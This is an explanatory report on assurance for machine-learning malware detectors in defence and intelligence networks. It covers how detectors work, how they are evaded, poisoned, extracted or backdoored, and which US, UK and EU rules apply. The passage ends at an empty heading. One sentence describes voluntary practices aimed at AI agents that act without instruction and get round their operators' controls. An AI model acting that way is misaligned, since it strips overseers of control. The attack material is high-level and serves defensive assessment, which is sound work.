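# Trusted computing and assurance for machine-learning malware detection in defence and intelligence systems

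## How a machine-learning malware detector works and what assurance means

Malware is software that harms the person or organisation whose computer runs it, for instance by stealing documents or giving an outsider control of the machine. A malware detector is software that labels a file, a process or a network session as malicious or benign. A machine-learning malware detector chooses the label at least partly by using a trained model, which is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted using a large collection of files with known labels. Many of these detectors are part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which collects data from workstations and servers, raises alerts and lets operators respond.

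Defence and intelligence organisations use these detectors against opponents who have the money and motive to study them. Deciding how far to rely on a detector requires assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a system meets its stated requirements. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) was written for a working group of the US Department of Defense and the US intelligence agencies. It calls for assurance because an adversary who deceives a model may cause catastrophic failure in a mission that depends on it.

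In an invented example, a defence network of 50,000 workstations produces 10 million new files a month, or 200 per workstation. Of these, 100 are malicious, or one in 100,000. The detection rate is the share of the 100 malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 9,999,900 benign files that it flags. With so many benign files, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than analysts can handle.

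### From file to verdict

Suppose that one of the 100 is a Windows program that a user has just downloaded and no security company has seen before. The detector first compares it with known files, because this check takes the least computation. A signature is a pattern, such as a run of bytes or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), that identifies a known piece of malware. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, describe how analysts create one. An analyst looks for an existing report on the suspicious file and, if there is none, takes the file apart or runs it under observation. The analyst then writes a pattern, checks that it does not flag the wrong programs, and sends it to customers' machines in an update. Signatures work fast and raise few false alarms, but they depend on someone having already found the malware or a close relative.

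Security companies keep the internal design of their products secret, so the clearest public account of what happens next is a reconstruction. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built OBELISK, an open system that follows the order they infer from vendors' documents. Its signature stage holds 236 malware patterns and a list of 2,648 known Windows files that pass without further checks. The patterns are those that remained after they discarded every rule that flagged a benign training file. Together, the patterns and the list settled about a fifth of the 100,212 training files. The unknown program matches neither, so it moves to the next stage.

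Static analysis, the next stage, examines the file without running it. One approach first reduces the file to features, which are numbers that specialists expect to be informative. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a feature set that turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. The numbers include the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, fields from its headers, matches against 76 strings or string patterns, and details of its signing certificates. Another 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malware often breaks the format's rules.

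The model then turns the features into a score. In the detector that Joyce and colleagues trained, each of 500 small decision trees passes the file through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features and ends at a value. The model adds the values into a sum s and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score behaves like the probability that a file is malicious only where the mix of files resembles the training set, and half of the EMBER2024 training files were malware.

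Someone must set a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Joyce and colleagues reported that their model, tested on files newer than its training files, flagged 94.48% of malicious files at the threshold where it flagged 1% of benign ones. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms and fewer detections. OBELISK can use two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. A file with a score p ≤ δ counts as benign, a file with p ≥ 1 − δ counts as malicious, and anything in between goes to a slower stage. With δ = 0.01, the detector blocks a program that scores 0.995, releases one that scores 0.004 and sends one that scores 0.6 to the slower stage. This saves a great deal of computing, because with a single threshold every apparently benign file would also have to go through the slower stage. However, a malicious file that scores δ or less is never examined again.

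The slow stage is dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs. The detector runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the system functions the program calls, the network connections it opens and the files it changes. A second model then scores the record. This can expose a packed program, which gives a static model little to analyse because its contents stay compressed or encrypted until it starts. But some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing malicious inside it, or waits until the time limit has passed. Ponte and colleagues note that dynamic models often do worse than static ones when each is used alone, and they treat the sandbox as a last line of defence. Products also observe programs on the workstation, which catches behaviour that never appeared in the sandbox, but only after the program has started running there.

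The stages differ widely in how long they take. Ponte and colleagues put signatures at hundredths of a second per file, the static model at fractions of a second and dynamic analysis at several seconds. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured a static model that scored more than 99% of new programs within 50 milliseconds at up to 200 a second on one modest graphics processor. The illustrative deployment produces about four new files a second on average, so static scoring can keep up. If a tenth of the files went on to a sandbox for ten seconds each, four sandboxes would have to run continuously. That is manageable, but the share sent to a sandbox can rise sharply. In Canale's tests, the static stage escalated 30% of benign files that came from an unfamiliar set of development tools.

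The next step depends on the product. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender Antivirus first uses local models and behavioural analysis, and if these are inconclusive, it sends data about the file to a cloud service. It can also delay opening the file until a verdict arrives. Without the cloud connection, only the local models and similar functions remain, so a classified network that cannot reach the vendor's cloud would have to rely on those or host an equivalent service itself. When a product judges a file malicious, it normally blocks or quarantines the file and raises an alert. It takes no action on files it judges benign, so malware it misses leaves no alert for an analyst to review.

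Stages can also fail outright, for example when a sandbox crashes or the parser cannot read a malformed file. The developer then has to choose a default label. Defaulting to "benign" lets some malware through, while defaulting to "malicious" blocks legitimate work. Ponte and colleagues left such files out of their evaluation, so OBELISK's published figures do not measure the effect of either choice.

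### Why defence users wanted learned detectors

Machine learning was attractive because it offered a way to detect malware that nobody had seen before. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) argued in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that signatures fail on new malware even when it does the same things as the old, and that most computing environments contain programs found nowhere else. The volume of new malware has not fallen since. Vhito and colleagues cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute, a German testing laboratory, of more than 30 million new malware strains and potentially unwanted programs in the first half of 2026. Defence networks face a further risk, because a capable opponent has the resources to write malware for one target and use it once.

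The other argument for learned detectors was speed. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a policy study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the hope that these detectors would find deeper patterns common to malicious code and react without waiting for a person. It quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster".

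Part of the early research came from inside government. Raff and colleagues introduced MalConv, a neural network that takes in a program's raw bytes and needs no list of features. Their affiliations were the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, the chip company NVIDIA, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2020) describes the laboratory as its own, founded in 1957 in partnership with the University of Maryland. Two of the people behind EMBER2024 also listed the laboratory as their affiliation. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) credits MalConv with pioneering raw-byte detection, which researchers now pursue with transformers, the network design behind large language models.

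MalConv has to handle sequences of two million bytes or more. It replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because the same byte value can mean different things in an instruction, a piece of text or an icon. A set of 128 filters then passes over the file in blocks of 500 bytes. For each filter, the model keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, because the harmful part of an infected program may be very small and averaging over the whole file would dilute its effect. The final layers turn these responses into a score.

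MalConv was trained on about two million files from an antivirus company. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) was 94.0% on publicly collected test files and 90.9% on the company's own test files. An error rate around that level would be too high for automatic blocking in the illustrative deployment. Raff and colleagues also intended it for a more modest job, ranking suspicious files so that analysts open the worst ones first.

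The same research showed that models trained on benign files from a clean Windows installation learned to recognise software from Microsoft rather than benign software in general. Canale's single-author study of 184,103 Windows files found a related failure. MalConv caught 99.92% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the benign software came from familiar development tools. When Canale held one whole family of benign software out of training, MalConv gave 18% of those unfamiliar files a malware score above 0.999, and no threshold that kept false alarms to 1% or less caught any malware. A feature-based model in the same test still caught 99.2%. Defence networks often run software built in-house or by small contractors, so this problem is likelier there than in an ordinary office.

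### Four points of attack

The malware discussed so far was new but not designed to defeat the detector. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies deliberate attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life cycle in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone attacking a malware detector can act on four things: the file shown to the model, the training data, the trained model, and the software and computer around it.

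Evasion means altering malware so that a trained detector labels it benign but the malware still works. It takes the least access of any attack, because the attacker already controls the file. Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector, and Ponte and colleagues define four levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker knows nothing about the system and practises on a substitute model, hoping that the result carries over. At the other three, the attacker has the signatures, the static model, or both. These assumptions are realistic, because vendors install signatures and models on customers' machines, where a determined person can extract them. Hoffman recounts a case in which researchers reverse-engineered a deployed antivirus engine, found character sequences that its model associated with benign files, and used them to get malware past it. In OBELISK's tests, attackers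 with more knowledge evaded the system more often.

Poisoning requires earlier access, because the attacker tampers with training data or labels to make the trained model err in a chosen way. To do this, the attacker must know roughly where the developer collects files and how it labels them. EMBER2024 drew its files from VirusTotal, a public service that scans submissions with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious when at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign when none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. An outsider can therefore get a file considered for such a collection fairly easily, but controlling its label would require misleading many companies at once. The wait helps catch malware that is missed at first, as 6,315 malicious files in the dataset had passed every product on their first scan.

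Hoffman imagines a commercial vendor that protects a government network and updates its model with data from all its clients. Events on unrelated networks would then shape the government's detector, so an attacker could influence it without touching the government's own machines. Detectors that keep learning from live data are also vulnerable to what Shipp and colleagues call a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker shifts the data so gradually that the current model classes each step as normal.

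Reading the trained model and changing it are separate threats. An attacker who can only read the model gains knowledge that helps malware evade detection. Even without the model file, an attacker may be able to build a working copy by querying the model repeatedly, which *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a model extraction attack. To change the model, an attacker needs access to the supplier's development or update system, and can then substitute another model or insert a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Ordinary test files are unlikely to reveal it because the customer does not know the trigger. Poisoned training data can also produce a backdoor.

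An attacker who controls the surrounding software or computer, for example through administrator rights on a workstation or on the server that distributes settings and updates, needs no knowledge of machine learning. The attacker could change a threshold, extend the list of files that pass unchecked or keep alerts from reaching anyone, all without altering the model. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. For a detector, it includes the model file, the operating system, the code that extracts features and the update service. "Trusted" means that security depends on the component, whether or not it deserves the trust. Shipp and colleagues complained in 2020 that research on defences concentrated on the model and neglected the other components.

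### Trusted computing, assurance, certification and authorisation

Purchasers and suppliers often use the terms trusted computing, certification, authorisation and assurance as if each implied the others. Trusted computing is hardware and software that let a computer prove which code it has started and protect keys from that code. The proof is an attestation, a signed report from the hardware. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a product version met a published set of requirements. A common form of these requirements is a protection profile, which is written for one kind of product and evaluated under an international standard, the Common Criteria. Authorisation is an accountable official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let a system operate. Assurance, as defined above, is the grounds for confidence.

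The illustrative deployment could have any one of them and lack the other three, as these invented cases show.

| The network has | What that could look like | Why the other three are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing | Each workstation's hardware signs a report that the expected detector started | Nobody has tested the detector, no body has certified it, and no official has approved its use |
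| Assurance | The network's engineers have tested the detector on their own files, traced its training data and inspected its host computers | The hardware cannot report what it started, the supplier never applied for a certificate, and the official has yet to decide |
| Certification | A recognised body certified version 7 of the product | The network runs version 9 with a new model that nobody has examined, on hardware without attestation, and the official has refused approval |
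| Authorisation | In an emergency an official signs for the risk of running an untested detector | The signature records a decision and supplies no evidence about the detector, its certificate or its host |

In practice the four overlap. A signed hardware report adds to assurance because it links the version engineers tested to the version now running. A certificate adds assurance only for what its requirements cover. An authorisation granted elsewhere adds less than it seems to, because the official who granted it accepted the risk for a different network, with different files and perhaps different adversaries. "Certified" also has a second meaning in this field. Certified robustness, which a product certificate does not imply, is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's decision.

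NCSC's principles are meant to inform the people who build the system and own its risk. NCSC states that they are not a comprehensive assurance framework and provide no checklist. An official who must authorise the detector on the 50,000 workstations therefore has to check which point of attack each document covers. A hardware report covers the computer but not poisoned training data. A test against altered malware covers the file, and its results apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

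## What defence and intelligence bodies require

No single rulebook covers the official's decision about the detector on the 50,000 workstations. Presidents, legislators, ministries and security agencies have all issued relevant documents, but most were written with other kinds of software in mind. An assessor, who gathers and examines evidence for the official, therefore starts by working out which documents apply and whom each one binds.

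The government body that owns or runs a network must follow binding rules. A supplier must follow a contractual rule only because it is in a signed contract. Nobody has to follow advice, although an official who sets it aside may have to explain why after an intrusion. The same text can change category. An NSA recommendation becomes contractual when a purchasing officer copies it into a contract, and it would become binding if a committee with the authority issued it as a directive.

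### Which networks and products the American rules reach

The strictest American rules apply to national security systems. In US law, these are systems that serve intelligence work, military command, weapons or the direct conduct of military and intelligence missions, or that hold classified information. The term mostly excludes routine payroll and logistics systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) uses this definition and adds two categories from federal information-security law, covering sensitive systems of the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The illustrative network qualifies under either definition because it carries classified files.

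Some rules apply only to artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A model that scores a file and triggers its quarantine appears to fit this definition. A list of signatures written by analysts fits it much less well, so a vendor could argue that only part of its product is AI. It is better for an assessor to treat the whole product as covered, because the signature stage, the model and the thresholds produce the verdict together.

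### NSPM-11 and its assurance clause

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It governs AI across the defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems, but it does not mention malware. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, so an assurance plan that cites the older document needs revision. NSPM-11 binds agencies but gives suppliers and private citizens no right to enforce it in court.

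Its assurance clause requires agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions of these terms decide what a tester has to show. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not intend. Controllability means people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Steerability means people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, which suits a chatbot better than a malware detector. For a detector, the nearest equivalents are probably retraining and moving the threshold.

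None of the definitions mentions an attacker. A detector could be reliable "under given conditions" on last year's files and still fail on malware altered for the network it protects, because the attacker chooses the conditions. The robustness requirement is the better basis for demanding tests against altered malware, although NSPM-11 sets no minimum performance level.

The clause requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Many malware detectors give their vendors all of these powers. A vendor can let a licence lapse, withdraw a cloud service or send out a new model overnight. The approval requirement therefore conflicts with the way security products normally receive updates. A contract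 can forbid a vendor to misuse its access, but it can't stop an intruder who has broken into the vendor's systems. Stopping both requires a technical measure, such as an update server that the network's operator controls.

Agencies must also test and validate AI systems for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The methods depend on documents that NSPM-11 ordered others to write. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. A search in early October found no published policy. A joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, with baseline security practices, was due on 3 October, as were standard methods for testing and evaluation. White House officials review both before any publication, and the test methods may be classified.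 An assessor with the right clearance should ask for them, because a public search cannot establish whether they exist.

NSPM-11 affects suppliers mainly through their contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's main requirements, including assurance, will become contract terms. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Network operators could therefore lose a malware detector for reasons unrelated to its performance, so they need a plan for replacing it.

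### The committee that sets the rules for classified networks

NSPM-12, signed a week later, covers the security of national security systems, whether or not they contain AI. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and rescinded the two documents that much of the earlier regime was based on, National Security Directive 42 of 1990 and National Security Memorandum 8 of 2022. Agencies that own or operate these systems must comply with the committee's directives. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) interprets the memorandum as covering contractors that operate such systems for an agency. The duties of a company that only sells the agency a detector come from its contract instead.

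Under the White House memorandum, a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. The NSA's director, who acts through a deputy, is one of four members, alongside the chief information officers of the defence department, the intelligence community and the federal government. Press accounts disagree about who leads the committee, and Hernandez (2026), in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*, reported that the NSA's director would. The confusion may arise because the director also holds the separate post of National Manager for National Security Systems and the NSA staffs the committee's secretariat.

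The committee issues the standing directives. The National Manager advises it and can issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to take any lawful action on a system in response to a substantial threat. If intelligence showed that an adversary had corrupted a vendor's model, the National Manager could presumably order agencies to disconnect that detector within hours. The National Manager also runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems.

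NSPM-12 requires national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the committee provides otherwise. This is the most useful provision for an assessor because it sets a public minimum for these systems, even where the committee's own additions are hard to obtain.

The memorandum also ordered a review of everything the committee had issued before. A roadmap was due by 11 August 2026 and the review by 10 September. The committee then had 90 days from the review's completion to rescind or harmonise the policies it identified, so the last changes would come by about 9 December if the timetable held. A search found no published result of the review. NSPM-12 did not itself cancel the committee's existing policies, and at least one, Policy 15, is still in use. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* explains that Policy 15 requires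 new commercial national security systems to support encryption that can withstand quantum computers from 2027. The policy may well apply to a malware detector too, through the cryptography that signs its updates and protects its connection to a server.

Until the review ends, the assessor has to check the status of each instruction on the day of use. NSPM-12 requires the secretariat to keep an authoritative portal of the committee's guidance, with access for system owners at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. The assessor should consult that portal and the committee's rule on buying evaluated products, which depends on protection profiles.

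The same administration wants more AI in cyber defence soon. In the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president takes credit for removing bureaucratic constraints on AI developers. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the order as directing the committee, the defence department and others to prioritise AI-enabled cyber defence. That summary was machine-generated, and no editor had reviewed it. If it is accurate, officials will feel pressure to approve learned detectors while the test methods meant to support approval are still under review.

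### What Congress added

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defence department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy for the cybersecurity and governance of its AI and machine-learning systems. The threats that the policy must address include chatbot threats, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and model tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, which also apply to malware detectors.

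Section 1513 directs the department to build a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, and to add that framework to its contracting rules. Section 1533 sets up a team from across the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

All three sections require the department to write rules, but none states what a detector must do. A supplier has no obligations under section 1513 until a clause in its contract imposes them. The act is therefore not evidence that a detector is secure, and an assessor should not cite it as such.

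### The authorisation process

The Pentagon uses the Risk Management Framework to decide whether a system may operate. The department's components must follow the framework, which is set out in Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01 and based on a seven-step NIST process. In the illustrative case, the network's owner first prepares by assigning roles and identifying the main risks. The owner then rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, selects security controls (safeguards from a catalogue) to match the rating, and puts them in place. An assessor examines the controls and reports the weaknesses. The authorising official reads the report and a plan for fixing the weaknesses, and can then authorise operation, authorise it with conditions, permit only a limited test, or refuse. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

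A detector usually goes through this process as one component of a network, which makes it easy to underrate. It runs with high privileges on every workstation, reads nearly every file and can quarantine any of them. An attacker who controlled it could read documents as well as hide malware, and a faulty model could quarantine software that a mission needs. The owner therefore has reason to give it the highest rating given to any part of the network.

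The control catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, explicitly covers malware detection in control SI-3, "Malicious Code Protection". SI-3 calls for protection where files enter and leave a system, using signatures, other methods or both. The organisation must keep the mechanism up to date, scan files, decide what happens when it detects malicious code, and deal with false alarms and their effect on availability. A higher-level NIST standard, FIPS 200, also requires protection from malicious code. These requirements apply to national security systems through NSPM-12's minimum, unless the committee decides otherwise.

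SI-3 sets no minimum detection rate, so a detector that missed half of all new malware could satisfy it if it was installed, up to date and configured as the plan describes. Under an optional addition to the control, operators introduce harmless test code and confirm that the detector flags it and that the alert reaches someone. This test is worth running because it reveals a broken alert channel, but every product recognises the standard test file, so passing does not show whether the detector would catch unfamiliar malware.

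So the rule on malware sets no level of performance, and the robustness requirement does not mention malware, which leaves someone on the network to set the level. If its analysts can investigate 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month, and the network handles 9,999,900 benign files a month, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate is about 0.03%. The claim that the detector meets SI-3 can then be tested by checking whether it finds a stated share of recent malware at a threshold that flags no more than 0.03% of this network's benign files.

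In September 2025 the department announced a successor approach, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with phases for design, build, test, onboarding and operations. It puts more weight on automation and continuous monitoring and less on periodic paperwork, which suits a product whose model may change every week. But automated monitoring covers what is easy to measure, such as whether the detector is running and when it last updated, and a detector can pass both checks while malware evades it. The construct also encourages officials to accept one another's assessments. This is reasonable for facts about a malware detector's supplier, but risky for its error rates, because they depend on the files on the particular network.

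### Advice from the NSA

The NSA has published more material applicable to learned malware detectors than any other American body, and nearly all of it is advisory. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote the material on AI. In autumn 2026 the NSA's website calls this centre the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, with a remit covering national security systems and defence contractors. The page does not explain the new name, which probably results from an order of 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, executive agencies must use the new term in official communications, but it covers the same technologies as before and older documents need not be changed. An assessor should search under both names. The centre's place in the agency may also change. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center,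 and Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the Collaboration Center's future was unclear.

The centre describes its subject as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". For a malware detector, these correspond fairly closely to poisoning, evasion and model extraction.

The guidance closest to the illustrative case is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024. According to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*, it is meant for owners of national security systems and defence companies that deploy AI built by somebody else. Its recommendations include checking the origin and integrity of model files with digital signatures, restricting access to the model's weights, monitoring the model's behaviour in use, and fully evaluating each new version before it replaces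 the old one. A detector that receives models automatically from its vendor will meet the last recommendation only if the network's operators hold each one back for testing, which leaves the network with older protection in the meantime.

Guidance on AI data followed on 22 May 2025, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes data as a vital element of the AI supply chain. The guidance concentrates on where data comes from, whether someone has maliciously modified it, and data drift, the gradual divergence of a model's inputs in use from its training data. It recommends tracking the origin of data and protecting its integrity with signatures. These measures would show that nobody altered a malware collection after the developer assembled it, but not that its labels were right at the start. For a collection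 like EMBER2024, the accuracy of the labels depends on the verdicts of other antivirus products.

A third document divides AI supply chains into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, purchasers should use it when they write questions and requirements for vendors. The advice is meant to be written into contracts, and an assessor can easily turn it into a questionnaire. The vendor's answers are unverified claims from an interested party until someone checks them, for instance by examining the model for backdoors, a problem that the US intelligence community's TrojAI programme addressed.

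ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports ten voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA for incidents in the training and evaluation of frontier models. The practices address AI agents that act without instruction and get round their operators' controls. They add little to the assessment of a model made of 500 decision trees, which does not behave this way, but would become relevant if a vendor used AI agents to investigate alerts.

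### British and European documents

In Britain the binding document for defence is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Its first part, published in November 2024, is direction, which defence organisations must follow, as opposed to guidance, which helps them to follow it. It covers AI in defence from planning to disposal, including malware detectors that use AI, but sets no requirement for detecting malware. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how it applies the policy, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they build or buy. The ethical risks of a malware detector are modest compared with those of a weapon, so it may go through a lighter approval process, but this would not mean that its security risk was low.

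JSP 936 does not bind Britain's civilian intelligence agencies, which lie outside the Ministry of Defence. The agencies, like anyone else, can use the NCSC's machine-learning principles, which are advisory and which the NCSC does not present as a full assurance framework. The principles cover design, development, deployment and operation. Two of them apply directly to malware detectors: the advice to limit what an adversary can learn about the system, and the warning about models that keep learning from live data. An assessor can use the principles to look for missing evidence, but no one can verify a claim that a system complies with them.

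The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, published *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* in 2021 in its series of short "biscuit books". It introduces the subject without creating any duties, and is useful for an official who has authorised many networks but never a trained model.

A more practical proposal came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), Powell and Oswald considered government customers that buy models they did not build, as in the illustrative network. Suppliers would complete a system card, a structured document covering a system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics, which the customer would then review. The card is advisory until a customer makes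 it a condition of purchase. The card would give an assessor most of what vendors now keep private, including the source of the training data and the conditions of past tests.

This is in tension with the NCSC's advice to limit what adversaries can learn, because a card that lists a detector's features, thresholds and known weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. Giving the card a security marking and few readers can reconcile the two. However, a vendor that sells the same model to thousands of civilian customers may hesitate to write down the model's weaknesses. The supplier also chooses what goes on the card, so its value depends on whether the customer employs people who can challenge the contents.

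The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU member states, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. It covers standards, verification methods, law, ethics and human factors, to prepare for a shared European approach. It is advisory and deals with AI in general. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion does not cover a commercial detector bought by both banks and defence ministries. However, according to the act's recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Being a safety component is one way a system can be classed as high-risk, so the act's strictest requirements will seldom apply to a malware detector.

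### Reliance under monitoring

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2019) that trust is the wrong aim, although much of this literature promises trustworthy AI. They defined trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. They held that AI in cybersecurity does not deserve such trust, because an attacker can corrupt the data or the model, and a corrupted system may behave normally until the attacker needs it to fail. Nobody can foresee all the ways such a system may err, so testing before deployment cannot justify leaving it unsupervised afterwards. They recommended reliance instead, which means delegating the task while keeping control over how it is done.

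They asked for three measures for important national systems. Reliable suppliers should develop and train the models themselves, using data they have collected and checked. Developers should train models against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. Providers should keep an exact copy of the deployed system in a controlled environment, attack it regularly to establish how it normally behaves, and investigate whenever the deployed system behaves differently.

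The rules are closer to the core of this argument than their vocabulary suggests. In NSPM-11, controllability means monitoring a system and being able to correct it. The Pentagon's process ends with continuous monitoring, and the NSA advises operators to watch a model's behaviour in use. But policy contradicts the argument on who should build the model. Under NSPM-11, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI and develop their own only when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The White House relies on contract clauses and the power to approve changes, whereas Taddeo and colleagues wanted closer control of development and data. Agencies have a good reason to buy malware detectors, because a vendor with millions of customers sees new malware that a single ministry would never collect.

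Monitoring is the weaker part of the argument, because a missed file raises no alert. Suppose the detector on the illustrative network catches 95 of the month's 100 malicious files. The other five are among almost 10 million files labelled benign. If analysts re-examined 10,000 of these at random, they would expect to find 10,000 × 5 / 10,000,000 = 0.005 missed files. To find one on average, they would have to examine about two million. Random checking is therefore impractical at this scale, and an operator can infer almost nothing about the detector from a quiet month.

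A copy of the model kept for comparison can reveal that an intruder has replaced the one on the network, because the two will disagree on the same files. It will not reveal a backdoor that came from the supplier, because both contain it, or a file altered to evade the model, because both give it the same score. Better evidence comes from sources that do not share the detector's weaknesses: a different product run on a sample of files, network sensors that detect an intruder's later activity, or test malware that a red team (people paid to attack the system) runs at known times on isolated workstations. The red team's tests give an actual detection rate, though only for the kinds of malware the team thought to use.

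The distinction between trust and reliance is also less clear in operation. At about four new files a second, people cannot supervise each verdict, so they delegate it in the way that Taddeo and colleagues warn against. People can still set the threshold, release quarantined files, return to an earlier model, and maintain other defences that work when the detector fails. Taddeo and colleagues' argument remains useful as advice on what to authorise. An official should approve a detector together with those controls, and should refuse one if nothing else on the network would reveal its failure.

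### From rules to claims

An assessor can test a claim about a particular detector on a particular network, but can't test a word such as "robust". In the table, "malware", "AI" or "software" shows why each rule applies to the detector. Only the NIST requirements apply because they name malicious code.

| Claim about the detector | Rule behind it | How the rule reaches it | Evidence needed | Who judges it |
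|---|---|---|---|---|
| It finds a stated share of recent malware while false alarms stay within what analysts can handle | NIST control SI-3, binding through NSPM-12; the number comes from the network's owner | Malware | Detection and false-alarm rates at one fixed threshold, on recent malware and this network's own benign files | Assessor, with the head of the analyst team |
| It still works against malware altered to evade it | Robustness and testing under NSPM-11, binding | AI | Attack tests on the exact version in use, with the attackers' knowledge and effort stated | Test team independent of the vendor |
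| Nobody has tampered with its training data or model | Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act, binding on the department; NSA data guidance, advisory; CETaS system card, contractual if the customer requires it | AI | Records of where data and labels came from, signatures on model files, an examination of the model itself | Assessor, with machine-learning specialists |
| No vendor or intruder can disable it or materially change it without approval | NSPM-11, binding on the agency and contractual for the vendor | AI | The contract clause, and a trial in which the network blocks an update and runs without the vendor's cloud | Contracting officer for the clause, assessor for the trial |
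| Each workstation runs the approved code, model and settings | NIST integrity and configuration controls, binding through NSPM-12 | Software | Hardware attestations and configuration records that cover the model file as well as the program | Network engineers, then the assessor |
| Operators would notice a failure and could correct it | Controllability under NSPM-11 and monitoring under the Risk Management Framework, both binding | AI and software | Exercises with test malware, results from independent sensors, a timed return to an earlier model | Head of the analyst team, reporting to the authorising official |
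| The evidence applies to the version now running | Risk Management Framework, binding; NSA deployment guidance, advisory | Software and AI | A record of each model change and the tests repeated after it | Authorising official |
| In a British defence organisation, a named person answers for its use | JSP 936, binding | AI | The appointment, the ethical risk assessment and the plan for assurance through the system's life | Responsible AI Senior Officer |

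## Securing the computer on which the detector runs

A malware detector relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read files from the disk, pass their contents to the detector, give it processor time and quarantine the files it flags. An attacker who controls the kernel can interfere with any of these steps. The attacker could give the detector a harmless file in place of the real one, stop it from running, or keep its alerts from leaving the workstation, so a model that normally catches 95 of every 100 malicious files could catch none.

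### How often intruders disable the detector

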